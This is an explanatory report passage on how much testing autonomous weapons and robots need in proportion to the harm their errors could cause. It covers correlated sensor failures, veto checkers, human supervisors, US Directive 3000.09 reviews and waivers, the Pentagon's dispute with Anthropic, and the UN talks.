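If the two channels share a tenth of their failures, adding the second makes the system about ten times safer, rather than the thousand times safer it would be if their failures were independent. Making each channel ten times more reliable would improve the pair only tenfold, compared with a hundredfold for an independent pair. Engineers may therefore gain more from removing a shared cause of failure than from improving either channel.

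Machine-vision channels that use similar inputs are far from independent. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small neural networks to recognise handwritten letters and simple photographs. When both networks were trained on the same pictures, their errors had a correlation of 0.71 to 0.74, even if their designs differed. Training them on separate pictures lowered the correlation to the 0.6 or so mentioned earlier. Penalising the networks for making the same mistakes brought the correlation on letters below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from 91% to about 72%.

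Voting helped little. When five networks each recognised about 91% of letters, their majority vote was right on 92%, whereas five independent networks of the same quality would have reached 99%. Different views of an object worked better, with an average correlation of about 0.25 when five networks each saw a three-dimensional digit from a different angle. These were toy problems on which single networks often failed, so the figures don't carry over directly to a car or a sentry, but they do make independence a poor default assumption.

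Different kinds of sensor may do better. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a driving-technology company, proposed three sensing systems that vote on whether a situation is dangerous. They aimed for at most one dangerous sensing mistake in a billion hours. If any two systems fail together about as rarely as independent ones would, the combined system can meet that goal even if each one errs about once in 100,000 hours. Engineers can then test each system for hundreds of thousands of hours instead of testing the whole for billions.

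They used physics to argue for this near-independence. Bad weather affects cameras but not radar, while stray metal objects affect radar but not cameras. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, but a camera tends to miss objects in fog and lidar tends to report objects that aren't there. The argument is plausible, but they did not measure the correlation, and the result is very sensitive to it. If two of the systems shared 1% of their dangerous misses, they would fail together about once in 10 million hours, which is 100 times the target rate. An enemy can also cause shared failures, for example with smoke that blocks both cameras and lidar.

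As with separately written programs, Gottschalk and colleagues found no shortcut to proving that shared failures are rare enough. A second channel can still justify a modestly stronger safety claim. Thirty thousand joint trials without a double failure would support a claim that both channels fail together at most once in 10,000 trials, however correlated their failures are. A claim of one in a million from the same trials would rest on an untested assumption.

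Requiring a backup channel to agree before the robot acts also makes the robot miss more intruders. If each of the two channels independently overlooks one intruder in ten, the robot will fail to act against 19 in 100.

### Simple checkers that can veto an action

A checker, which does much less than a full second channel, examines each action the main software proposes and blocks any that breaks a fixed rule. Jackson and colleagues describe how the Boeing 777 pairs its complex control software with a simpler second controller based on the older 747, which keeps the aircraft within safe limits. ASTM International's *Autonomous Flight* describes a standard, F3269, that applies a similar idea to drones with complex software.

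A checker is hard to build for a driverless car because it has to detect what is on the road. Jackson and colleagues want a checker that is simple enough to prove correct, allows safe actions and stops dangerous ones. They argue that a checker with its own perception software can't meet all three requirements. In a snowstorm, lidar picks up reflections from snowflakes. A simple checker that brakes for any nearby reflection will stop the car for snow, and one that ignores scattered reflections may miss a motorcycle. Software that can tell snow from a motorcycle is probably too complex to prove correct.

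Their solution is to make the main software supply evidence that its action is safe:

1. The main software proposes to drive on and selects lidar readings that show a clear road, leaving out the snowflakes.
2. The sensor has digitally signed every reading, so the software cannot invent any.
3. The checker confirms that every selected reading lies beyond the car's stopping distance, that the readings span the lane, and that the gaps between them are too small to hide an obstacle of a given size.
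4. If any of these checks fails, the checker blocks the action.

If the software wrongly discards readings from a real obstacle, it leaves a gap in the evidence, and the checker rejects it. Jackson and colleagues tested this on a one-tenth-scale car, using paper confetti as snow and plastic cables as fallen branches. The checker let the car drive through the confetti. When they altered the main software to ignore the branches, the checker stopped the car. The checker had 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the software that prepared the evidence, and they proved by hand that a slightly different version of it was correct.

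The proof covers the code but not whether the rule was well chosen. The checker cannot distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size, and a tall, very thin object could go undetected between sensor readings. The checker also depends on the sensors and brakes working.

The method suits driving because "the road is clear" has a simple physical meaning. A checker cannot tell whether a sentry gun has mistaken a shepherd for a rifleman, because "this person is an attacker" has no such meaning. It could still block shots outside a marked zone, or any shot after the first. An army can therefore rely heavily on the checker to limit where and how much the gun fires, but the checker provides almost no evidence that the gun picks the right people.

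Bloomfield and colleagues describe looser checks, which they call guards. One kind monitors the surroundings for problems such as poor light, and another monitors the software itself for signs of trouble. The second kind might make several slightly altered copies of a picture and raise an alarm if the network's answer keeps changing. They point out that this won't reliably catch unfamiliar inputs, because a network can be consistently wrong about something it has never seen.

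### Limits on use

Restricting a machine can reduce the proof it needs by a much larger factor than a second camera can. A limit that lowers severity or exposure raises the tolerable rate and so shortens the test. Suppose the army still accepts one wrongful death every ten years, but arms its sentries only during a night curfew, when they meet 10,000 harmless people a year instead of 100,000. It then replaces the rifles with stun devices that kill one person in 100:

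| How the army uses the sentries | Tolerable rate of wrongful engagements | Clean encounters needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rifles, day and night | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million |
| Rifles, curfew only | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Stun devices, curfew only | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |

At about 27 encounters a night across the fleet, a trial of 3,000 would take less than four months. But a rate of one in 1,000 would mean ten people wrongly shocked each year. If the army accepts only one a year, the rate has to be one in 10,000 and the trial takes three years. Once death becomes unlikely, a lesser harm such as a wrongful shock may determine how much testing the machine needs.

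The trial also has to take place during the curfew, because people who are out then may run or hide, and so look more like attackers. There also needs to be some evidence that the limit on when the sentries are armed works, though it doesn't have to work perfectly. If the sentries stay armed by mistake on one day in 100, they meet about 900 more people a year, which raises exposure by only 9%.

Limits on area work in a similar way, provided the machine knows where it is. A drone that relies on satellite navigation to stay inside its zone may leave it if an enemy jams the signal. Limits on duration reduce exposure and leave less time for the scene to change after a commander has checked it. Limits on target type can lower severity and make recognition easier. A gun that fires only at small, fast objects in the air doesn't have to tell shepherds from riflemen, although its falling rounds can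 still hit people on the ground.

Bloomfield and colleagues repeatedly list "deploy with limitations on use" as an answer to doubts, including when engineers can find no feasible way to control a hazard. They also suggest strictly defining suitable conditions and having staff check for them before each mission. Such limits make the machine less useful. Attackers who learn of the curfew rule can come by day, so soldiers still have to guard the fence then.

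### Licensing one task at a time

Task-based certification limits what a machine may do as well as where it may do it. The American aviation regulator, the FAA, starts from the principle that designers automate specific tasks rather than whole aircraft. It considers "autonomous aircraft" too broad a term for setting requirements, and even navigation may need to be divided into smaller tasks. The criteria for approval then depend on the task.

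The owner could license the warehouse robot separately to patrol, detect people, challenge them, follow them and call a guard. Mistakes in these tasks mostly cause annoyance, so a few weeks of trials might be enough. The owner would withhold the licence to use the stun device until there was much stronger evidence that the robot would use it safely. Most of the robot's value probably comes from the other tasks, so the owner would lose little by waiting. The Department of Defense's testing guidebook recommends this method but warns that realistic scenarios take time and money to develop and that judging complex decisions is partly subjective.

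Some engineers want the approval of autonomous systems to follow the licensing of people more closely. *How To Demonstrate AI System's Safety*, an opinion article in Aviation Week, observes that examiners on a test flight watch how the pilot flies and don't monitor the pilot's brain. It suggests judging neural networks by their behaviour too.

A flight test, like the army's rifle test, doesn't check what examiners already assume about people. *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots*, a dissertation on naval aviation, calls the qualification of military pilots "largely a trust process". A commanding officer who qualifies a pilot trusts that person to make decisions in abnormal situations that no test covered, but nobody has comparable grounds for trusting a network.

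Passing every task separately doesn't show that a machine can do the whole job. If a mission has five tasks and the machine succeeds at each 99% of the time, independently, it completes about 95% of missions. Errors can also arise between tasks. A robot might follow an intruder correctly, lose sight of him behind a shelf and then follow a cleaner instead. Each transition between tasks therefore needs its own test.

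### A human supervisor

Until the robot receives its final licence, a guard in a control room could approve each shock. Bloomfield and colleagues' templates don't cover using a human as a safeguard, but psychologists have studied the weaknesses of human monitors for decades.

In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it occasionally made a double jump. They missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half-hour and about 25% in the second. People also miss more targets when targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people searching pictures of cluttered bags missed 7% of the target objects when half the bags contained one, but 30% when only one bag in 100 did. A person supervising a reliable machine is looking for errors much rarer than one in 100.

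Even an alert supervisor may trust the machine when it is wrong. In 1999, Linda Skitka and colleagues had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed about 40% of the events it failed to report, while students without it missed about 3% of those events. The instruments showed the correct information to both groups.

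These volunteers were not trained guards, and real supervisors may do better. The Uber operator in Tempe and the Patriot crews in Iraq are reasons not to count on it.

Suppose the robot wrongly asks to shock staff once in 1,000 encounters, and the guard approves 30% of those requests. Staff then receive three shocks in 10,000 encounters, 30 times the tolerable rate. To meet the tolerable rate without the badge reader, the guard could approve no more than one in 100 of these requests.

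The owner can help the guard catch the robot's mistakes by providing independent information, such as a second camera and a list of who is in the building. Requiring the guard's approval for each shock also prevents shocks while the guard is inattentive, whereas a guard who can only cancel shocks lets every mistake through when not paying attention.

Owners can also test how well their guards catch mistakes. Airports insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans to check whether staff notice them, and the warehouse could send its guards fake requests to shock a cleaner. If the guards refused 300 in a row, the owner could be 95% confident that they wrongly approve no more than about one in 100 such requests. Frequent fakes should also keep the guards more alert, because requests they should refuse would no longer be rare.

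A soldier who has two seconds to cancel a sentry gun's shot has no time to check a second camera. The gun's safety case should count the supervisor as a safeguard only if trials with ordinary, tired crews show that they stop wrongful shots in time.

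## How rules for autonomous weapons tie proof to consequences

An official has to decide whether the evidence in an armed sentry's safety case is enough. In the United States, that official works under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which, at least as written, makes the amount of testing depend on the harm an error could do.

### What the directive asks of testers

Before a new autonomous weapon enters formal development, senior officials must check that plans exist to test it "to a sufficient standard consistent with the potential consequences of an unintended engagement". The standard must also reflect what could happen if an outsider tampered with the weapon. A robotic sentry with a grenade launcher should therefore need stronger evidence than one with a rifle, though the directive does not specify how much stronger.

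Tests must take place in realistic conditions and against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". A trial in which role-players walk upright towards the fence would not meet that requirement, though one in which Marines hide under cardboard boxes would come closer. Testers must also show that the weapon completes an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the engagement or request input from an operator.

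The directive defines failure broadly, with causes that include human error, confusing controls, jamming, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". A manufacturer therefore cannot dismiss a wrongful shot by blaming the crew or the enemy, which fits Wood's argument that armies should judge people and weapon together. But the same definition accepts some wrongful engagements for the sake of the mission.

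The directive refers developers to *MIL-STD-882E* for the details of safety engineering. That standard puts one death and five hundred deaths in the same top category, so it does little to help officials decide how much more testing the worse outcome needs.

All these testing rules apply to both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, whichever purchasing route the department uses. Far fewer weapons need the extra approvals from senior officials.

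### Two senior reviews

An autonomous weapon that is not exempt needs approval before formal development and again before fielding. Each time, the under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and a third official must all agree.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Third official | Under secretary for research and engineering | Under secretary for acquisition and sustainment |
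| Testing | Plans exist for tests that match the possible consequences | Tests have assessed performance in a way that matches the possible consequences |
| Failures | The design limits their probability and consequences | Safeguards are in place, and so is monitoring for changes in setting, data or use |
| Corrections | No separate check | Tests have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
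| Law | Lawyers have done a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed their review |

Before fielding a weapon, officials must verify that testers assessed its reliability, but the directive sets no result that the weapon must achieve. Officials can therefore refuse approval if they find the error rate unacceptable, or approve a weapon with a poor rate if they think the mission justifies it.

The reviewers are not very independent either. One of them, the under secretary for acquisition, is responsible for buying weapons. The head of the Pentagon's independent testing office, the director of operational test and evaluation, has no vote. The directive gives that office a representative on the working group that supports the reviewers, and requires the office to judge whether the weapons it oversees have passed rigorous tests.

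Outsiders cannot check how strictly the reviewers apply the standard. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. As of 2019, the Congressional Research Service knew of no weapon that had gone through the senior review, according to Lawfare, a national security law publication, which says it has seen no evidence of a change. In June 2026, DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* still described the department as largely unforthcoming. Officials may have demanded excellent evidence, or they may have hardly used the process.

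The 2023 revision made the process clearer but not much stricter. According to the defence news site Breaking Defense, it grew from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and the working group, but set no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. The directive does not ban any type of weapon.

### Whether the exemptions follow severity

The directive exempts four kinds of weapon from senior review:

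| Exempt weapon | What it may attack | Human role | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons | Anything, including people | An operator selects each target or specific group | A sentry gun that waits for a soldier to pick the target |
| Defence of bases, ships, aircraft and vehicles with people present | Equipment, in a sudden or massed attack | An operator can intervene | A ship's gun that shoots down missiles |
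| Defence of unmanned vehicles and vessels on operations | Equipment | An operator can intervene | A gun that protects a robot boat from drones |
| Non-lethal weapons that disable without physical impact | Equipment | No supervision required | A jammer that disables a drone |

These weapons still have to pass tests and legal review, but the directive doesn't require a panel of senior officials to approve them. The Pentagon's purchasing guidance must also require staff to document why a weapon is exempt.

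The exemptions depend mainly on who selects the target and whether the target is a person or a thing, which are only loosely related to how severe the consequences of an error could be. In military usage, a crewed aircraft counts as equipment, so a Patriot battery in automatic mode, with an operator who can stop it, would probably be exempt while it defends a base against missiles. Patriots killed three airmen in 2003, and an air defence error by the crew of the Vincennes killed 290 people in 1988.

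By contrast, a robot that stuns intruders on an army base without asking anyone would need both senior reviews, because it uses force on people. If its stun device kills one in 100 people it shocks, shooting down an airliner with 290 people on board is 29,000 times as severe, in expected deaths, as one wrongful shock.

The exemption for air defence has a reasonable justification. A missile may reach a ship within seconds, and hundreds of sailors can die if the gun cannot fire without permission, so the benefit is large as well as the possible loss. Missiles are also usually easier to recognise than combatants. But the need for speed during an attack doesn't justify a lighter review years earlier, because officials have time to examine the evidence before anybody fields the weapon.

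The exemption for protecting unmanned vehicles is harder to defend. A gun on a robot boat protects only equipment, yet it could still shoot down an aircraft with a crew. When the possible loss is the same but the benefit is smaller, officials should demand more confidence in the weapon. The directive does the reverse by omitting the limit to sudden or massed attacks that it applies when people are on board.

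Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from review, however powerful their warheads are. That is sensible if the operator checks each target, but the exemption depends on how the department intends to use the weapon. The Altius drone, Just Security's example, may be able to work without a person's approval even though its operators keep the final decision. The directive requires review of any weapon with a mode that is intended to be autonomous, and commanders are not allowed to move an exempt weapon into an unapproved use, though they would be strongly tempted to do so under heavy jamming.

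A rule based on severity would require an estimate of the worst plausible outcome of a single error and of a fault shared by the whole fleet. A missile battery near civilian air routes would then get a full review, and a stun robot in a locked warehouse might get a shorter one.

### Waivers for urgent need

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four senior officials involved in the reviews may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive them. The waiver covers the approval process but not the separate rules on testing. An army that receives one must still test its sentries rigorously, but the reviewers who would have checked that it did are no longer involved.

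Urgency can justify early use, as it did for the platoon expecting an attack within a week, but the waiver clause doesn't require officials to consider how much harm an unsafe weapon would do. An official could waive review on the same grounds for a sentry in an evacuated valley and a drone swarm over a city.

Congress has tried to make the process more visible. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, describe three duties that it has added through the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act:

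- Since the 2024 act, the department has had to brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive.
- The 2025 act requires yearly reports until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons that the department approves and deploys, including any with waivers.
- The 2026 act requires a written notice within 30 days of each waiver. The notice has to be unclassified, though it may have a classified annex, and must describe the weapon, the reasons and the expected duration.

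Basumallik and colleagues point out that the department does not have to tell Congress when a waiver lasts longer than expected, and they suggest requiring it to do so. The notice could also include an estimate of the worst possible harm and a summary of the tests done so far, so that legislators can judge the risk as well as the urgency.

### When a weapon has to go back

Test results can stop being valid when a weapon or its use changes, so the directive requires a modified weapon to pass both senior reviews again if its algorithms, missions, setting, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from what officials approved. Moving the sentry from a desert fence to a market town should clearly require new reviews, even if its code stays the same.

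Smaller changes need tests to confirm that they have not weakened "critical safety features". If an update adds a new operating state, such as searching or ready to fire, testers examine that state. If it changes how the weapon moves from one state to another, the testing office may order a new trial of the whole system.

This approach suits conventional software better than neural networks. Engineers could retrain the sentry's camera software without changing any operating state, yet the gun might begin to mistake children for attackers. The rule on changed algorithms could apply here, but only if somebody decides the new network is substantially different. Comparing old and new decisions on stored recordings, as described earlier, would be a much better basis for that judgement than a list of operating states.

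Under the directive, engineers should also be able to reprogram a weapon quickly. That helps when they have found a dangerous fault, but each fix also needs testing, and the directive has no guidance on how to choose between speed and testing.

### The missing number

Two officials can read the directive carefully and disagree about the same evidence, with nothing in the directive to settle which of them is right. Suppose they review the army's 125 sentries after a trial with 30,000 encounters and no wrongful engagement. The result supports an error rate below one in 10,000, which could still mean ten deaths a year. One official considers this proportionate because each error kills only one person. The other wants at most one death in ten years, which means a rate of one in a million.

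It does require the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee "the establishment of minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons. If the office has set any, it does not appear to have published them.

A threshold would need an error rate for each level of severity, a unit such as encounters or hours, and a required confidence. It would also need to account for fleet size. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon plans a new command to bring its scattered drone efforts together, with a first operating capability by 1 October 2027. Its mission includes rapidly building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities." If the command fields ten times as many drones, each will need a tenth of the error rate to keep expected harm the same.

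Testing alone could not show whether a weapon meets the strictest thresholds, which is the best objection to setting them. An official might then demand a meaningless certificate that the sentry errs less than once in a million encounters. But testing has the same limit when no threshold is written down. With a written threshold, officials who approve the sentry on weaker evidence at least have to acknowledge the gap and explain why they accept it.

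### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

The White House memorandum NSPM-11 set a deadline of 3 September for updating the directive, but no new text had been made public three months later. It is therefore unclear whether the update will keep, narrow or drop the link between testing and consequences.

One part of the memorandum directs agencies to speed up AI adoption by removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Another requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and calls for rigorous testing. The new directive has to be consistent with both. Neither part requires more evidence when an error could do more harm.

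The memorandum also ordered officials to submit standard test methods for AI in national security within 120 days, and to plan a test range. These could matter more than the rewritten directive, because the directive has always left others to decide what counts as a sufficient test. But the methods may remain partly secret, since the memorandum provides for publication only "where appropriate".

The memorandum requires the Pentagon to review the directive every year. The stated aim, CSIS notes, is to keep pace with AI's changing capabilities. The previous full revision took more than ten years, so regular reviews could help, for instance by incorporating lessons from incidents. But they could also make it easier to relax a rule shortly before a weapon would fail to meet it.

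Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona and a former Marine, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the order. He feared that a rushed update would weaken testing and lead to deaths among civilians, allies and American troops. He also argued that the United States could lose its bases or the right to fly over a country after one such incident, and that enemies might therefore manipulate a hastily fielded weapon to cause one.

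This argument concerns severity as well as probability. The number of deaths understates the harm if one wrongful strike could close an air base or a border shooting could start a war. Deliberate manipulation also makes the average error rate a poor guide. Gallego's letter asked whether the Pentagon had assessed this danger and requested answers by 26 June. About a week after sending it, he had not heard back, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

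Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version at the Pentagon, was less worried and told NOTUS that he trusted the military to put reliability first. Soldiers have a strong interest in weapons that work and don't shoot them. They have less reason to notice if a sentry protects them well but occasionally shoots a shepherd, so their caution protects civilians less.

### What Congress proposed

The armed services committees of both houses put rules on autonomous weapons into their drafts of the 2027 defence bill. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes the Senate text as much more detailed:

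| | House committee, 5 June | Senate committee, 10 June |
|---|---|---|
| Main approach | Tell the Pentagon to update its policy within a year of enactment | Write the senior reviews and testing criteria into law |
| Human role | Identify who authorises, supervises and can end each use of force | Allow supervision, intervention and manual control |
| Records | Less specific | Keep targeting data and a central record of failures and near-misses |

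The Senate text would make it harder for a defence secretary to abolish the reviews. Its testing standard closely follows the directive's wording, including "sufficiently robust to minimize failures", so the disagreement over what is sufficient would remain. Basumallik and colleagues add that the text does not directly address the urgent-need waiver, so it is unclear whether waivers would still be lawful.

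The central record is the most promising part. If every unit reported near-misses, testers could learn from events too rare for one unit to notice. But for testers to calculate an error rate, units would also have to report how many people, vehicles or aircraft their weapons encountered, just as driverless car companies would have to report miles driven.

Both drafts were still committee texts in the summer, and Liang thought it uncertain whether the Senate's rules would pass the full Congress. Leaving the details to the Pentagon would make the rules easier to update, but fixing them in law would make them harder to weaken when a war creates pressure for speed. Congress could combine the two approaches by requiring the Pentagon to set thresholds but letting it choose the numbers.

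### Cuts to the office that checks the tests

The directive assigns much of the work to the operational test office, which sets standards for realistic trials, approves the test plans of major programmes and can order more tests after a change. According to GAO, Hegseth told the office in May 2025 to cut civilian staff and drop any work that was redundant or not required by law.

Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the office lost nearly 100 civilian posts. The remaining officers had to cover more programmes, sometimes in kinds of warfare they didn't know well. Congress's auditors concluded that the reductions limit "the depth and breadth of oversight" and that troops could receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. The administration's next budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds,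 according to Liang.

The office's coverage was already limited where the Pentagon buys fastest. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that in February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 active programmes on a streamlined purchasing route. It had received $10.6 million in 2024 specifically to expand that oversight.

Most of these programmes are probably not autonomous weapons, and the armed services still test what the office doesn't oversee. The directive requires rigorous trials whether or not the office oversees them. But if the army judges the tests of a sentry it wants, the evidence is less independent, however severe an error could be. Giving the office more legal duties, as the Senate text would, does not help unless Congress also pays for the staff.

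The auditors surveyed officials from 10 military AI projects, including some that identify targets. According to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four said their requirements did not match the Pentagon's responsible AI guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment.

The sample is small, some projects were at an early stage, and the guidelines are not binding. Even so, the answers on monitoring are worrying, because the senior review requires a monitoring regime before an autonomous weapon is fielded. The division that teaches staff about the guidelines had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts by February.

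### The dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon quarreled publicly over proof of safety with one of its suppliers, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic argued that frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, are "not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". It wanted to keep contract terms that barred this use and domestic mass surveillance.

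In January, Hegseth had ordered a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. When Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions, the Pentagon responded in February and March with what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions". The dispute was over those restrictions, not military use in general. NOTUS cites reports that Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American campaign against Iran.

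A defence official told NOTUS in June that responsibility for lawful use lies with the operator and the chain of command, not with the software. The official also said that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive does not require this, and it has senior officials review whether to allow weapons that can fire without a person's approval.

Presidential policy has since moved towards the Pentagon on who decides, though this shift is not evidence about how reliable the models are. The White House's June memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can block or disable an AI system that troops depend on. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the new policy, as far as the law permits, though agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year.

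Anthropic's statement deserves some weight because a supplier knows its own model's weaknesses and rarely argues against selling more of it. But the company benefits from a reputation for caution, and it knows less about the missions than an army does. "Fully autonomous weapons" is also a very broad category. A model too unreliable to choose human targets in a village might be adequate for picking out drones over an empty sea, if it responds quickly enough.

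To settle the claim for one use, both sides would have to agree on the task, the operating limits and the tolerable rate before seeing any results. Testers could then repeat the disarmed trial described earlier, with a fixed version of the model deciding when the sentry would fire, and let a hostile team try to deceive the model.

Evidence that a model is unreliable could come quickly. Suppose the tolerable rate is one error per 10,000 encounters with harmless people, and the model's true rate is one in 100. The model would have an 80% chance of making at least two errors in 300 encounters, while a model that met the limit would have only about one chance in 2,300. Tests with volunteers could therefore strongly support Anthropic's claim within days.

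The opposite result would take much longer, because the army's 125 disarmed sentries would need nearly four months to gather the 30,000 error-free encounters that the rule of three requires. That result would apply only to the version and conditions tested. By then the company might have released a newer model, and engineers would have to show how far the old results applied to it.

The Pentagon's existing plans are unlikely to answer the question soon. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the 2026 defence act requires a standard framework for assessing AI models by June 2027 and the first assessments by January 2028. The requirement covers only systems with at least 500 users a year. A targeting model that a few dozen crews use could fall outside it, although its errors might be among the most severe.

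Until someone publishes trials of this kind, Anthropic's caution is the better default for weapons that would choose people as targets. This doesn't mean the supplier should have the final say, because an army could run the trials itself and prove the company wrong.

### International law and the UN talks

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that adds to the Geneva Conventions, also requires member states to determine whether using a new weapon would be illegal "in some or all circumstances". The United States has not joined the protocol, but Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews anyway, including of modified weapons.

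A lawyer cannot properly review a weapon under Article 36 without test results. The laws of war prohibit weapons that armies cannot direct at a specific military target, and a lawyer who doesn't know how often an autonomous sentry mistakes shepherds for attackers can't tell whether the prohibition applies to it. But the law sets no error rate at which a weapon becomes indiscriminate, and Article 36 does not prescribe a test method or a level of confidence. Governments review their own weapons and do not have to publish the results.

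The law accounts for severity through proportionality, which forbids attacks expected to cause excessive civilian harm compared with the military advantage. This resembles weighing loss against benefit, but a commander has to judge it for each attack, with knowledge that someone reviewing the weapon years earlier doesn't have. The reviewer can still set operating limits, since the sentry might be lawful in an empty desert but unlawful beside a market.

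Governments have put more effort into defining the human role than into defining how much proof of safety is needed. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, compares their standards. Britain asks for "appropriate human oversight", while NATO's principles refer to "appropriate levels of judgment and care". In September 2025, 42 states at the UN talks on autonomous weapons called for "meaningful human control". Any of these standards could require a soldier to supervise the sentry, but none gives testers a threshold for how many mistakes the soldier must catch.

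In 2019, participants in the talks adopted guiding principles under which risk assessment and mitigation should be part of designing, developing, testing and deploying weapons. That is compatible with demanding more evidence when the possible harm is more severe, but a government could also satisfy it with a short trial and a risk table.

On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draft a text, as The Science Diplomat (2026) reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. The governments did not decide whether the text will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

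The drafters could borrow the American requirement that testing match the possible consequences, since the United States would find it hard to call its own rule unreasonable. Agreeing on a numerical error rate would be much harder, because armies face different threats and value the lives at risk differently. Governments might more readily agree to publish how they test, as Regan and Davidovic suggest, and to retest a weapon when its software or setting changes. Other countries could then at least see whether an army had tested its autonomous sentry in fog, among strangers and against people trying to fool it.
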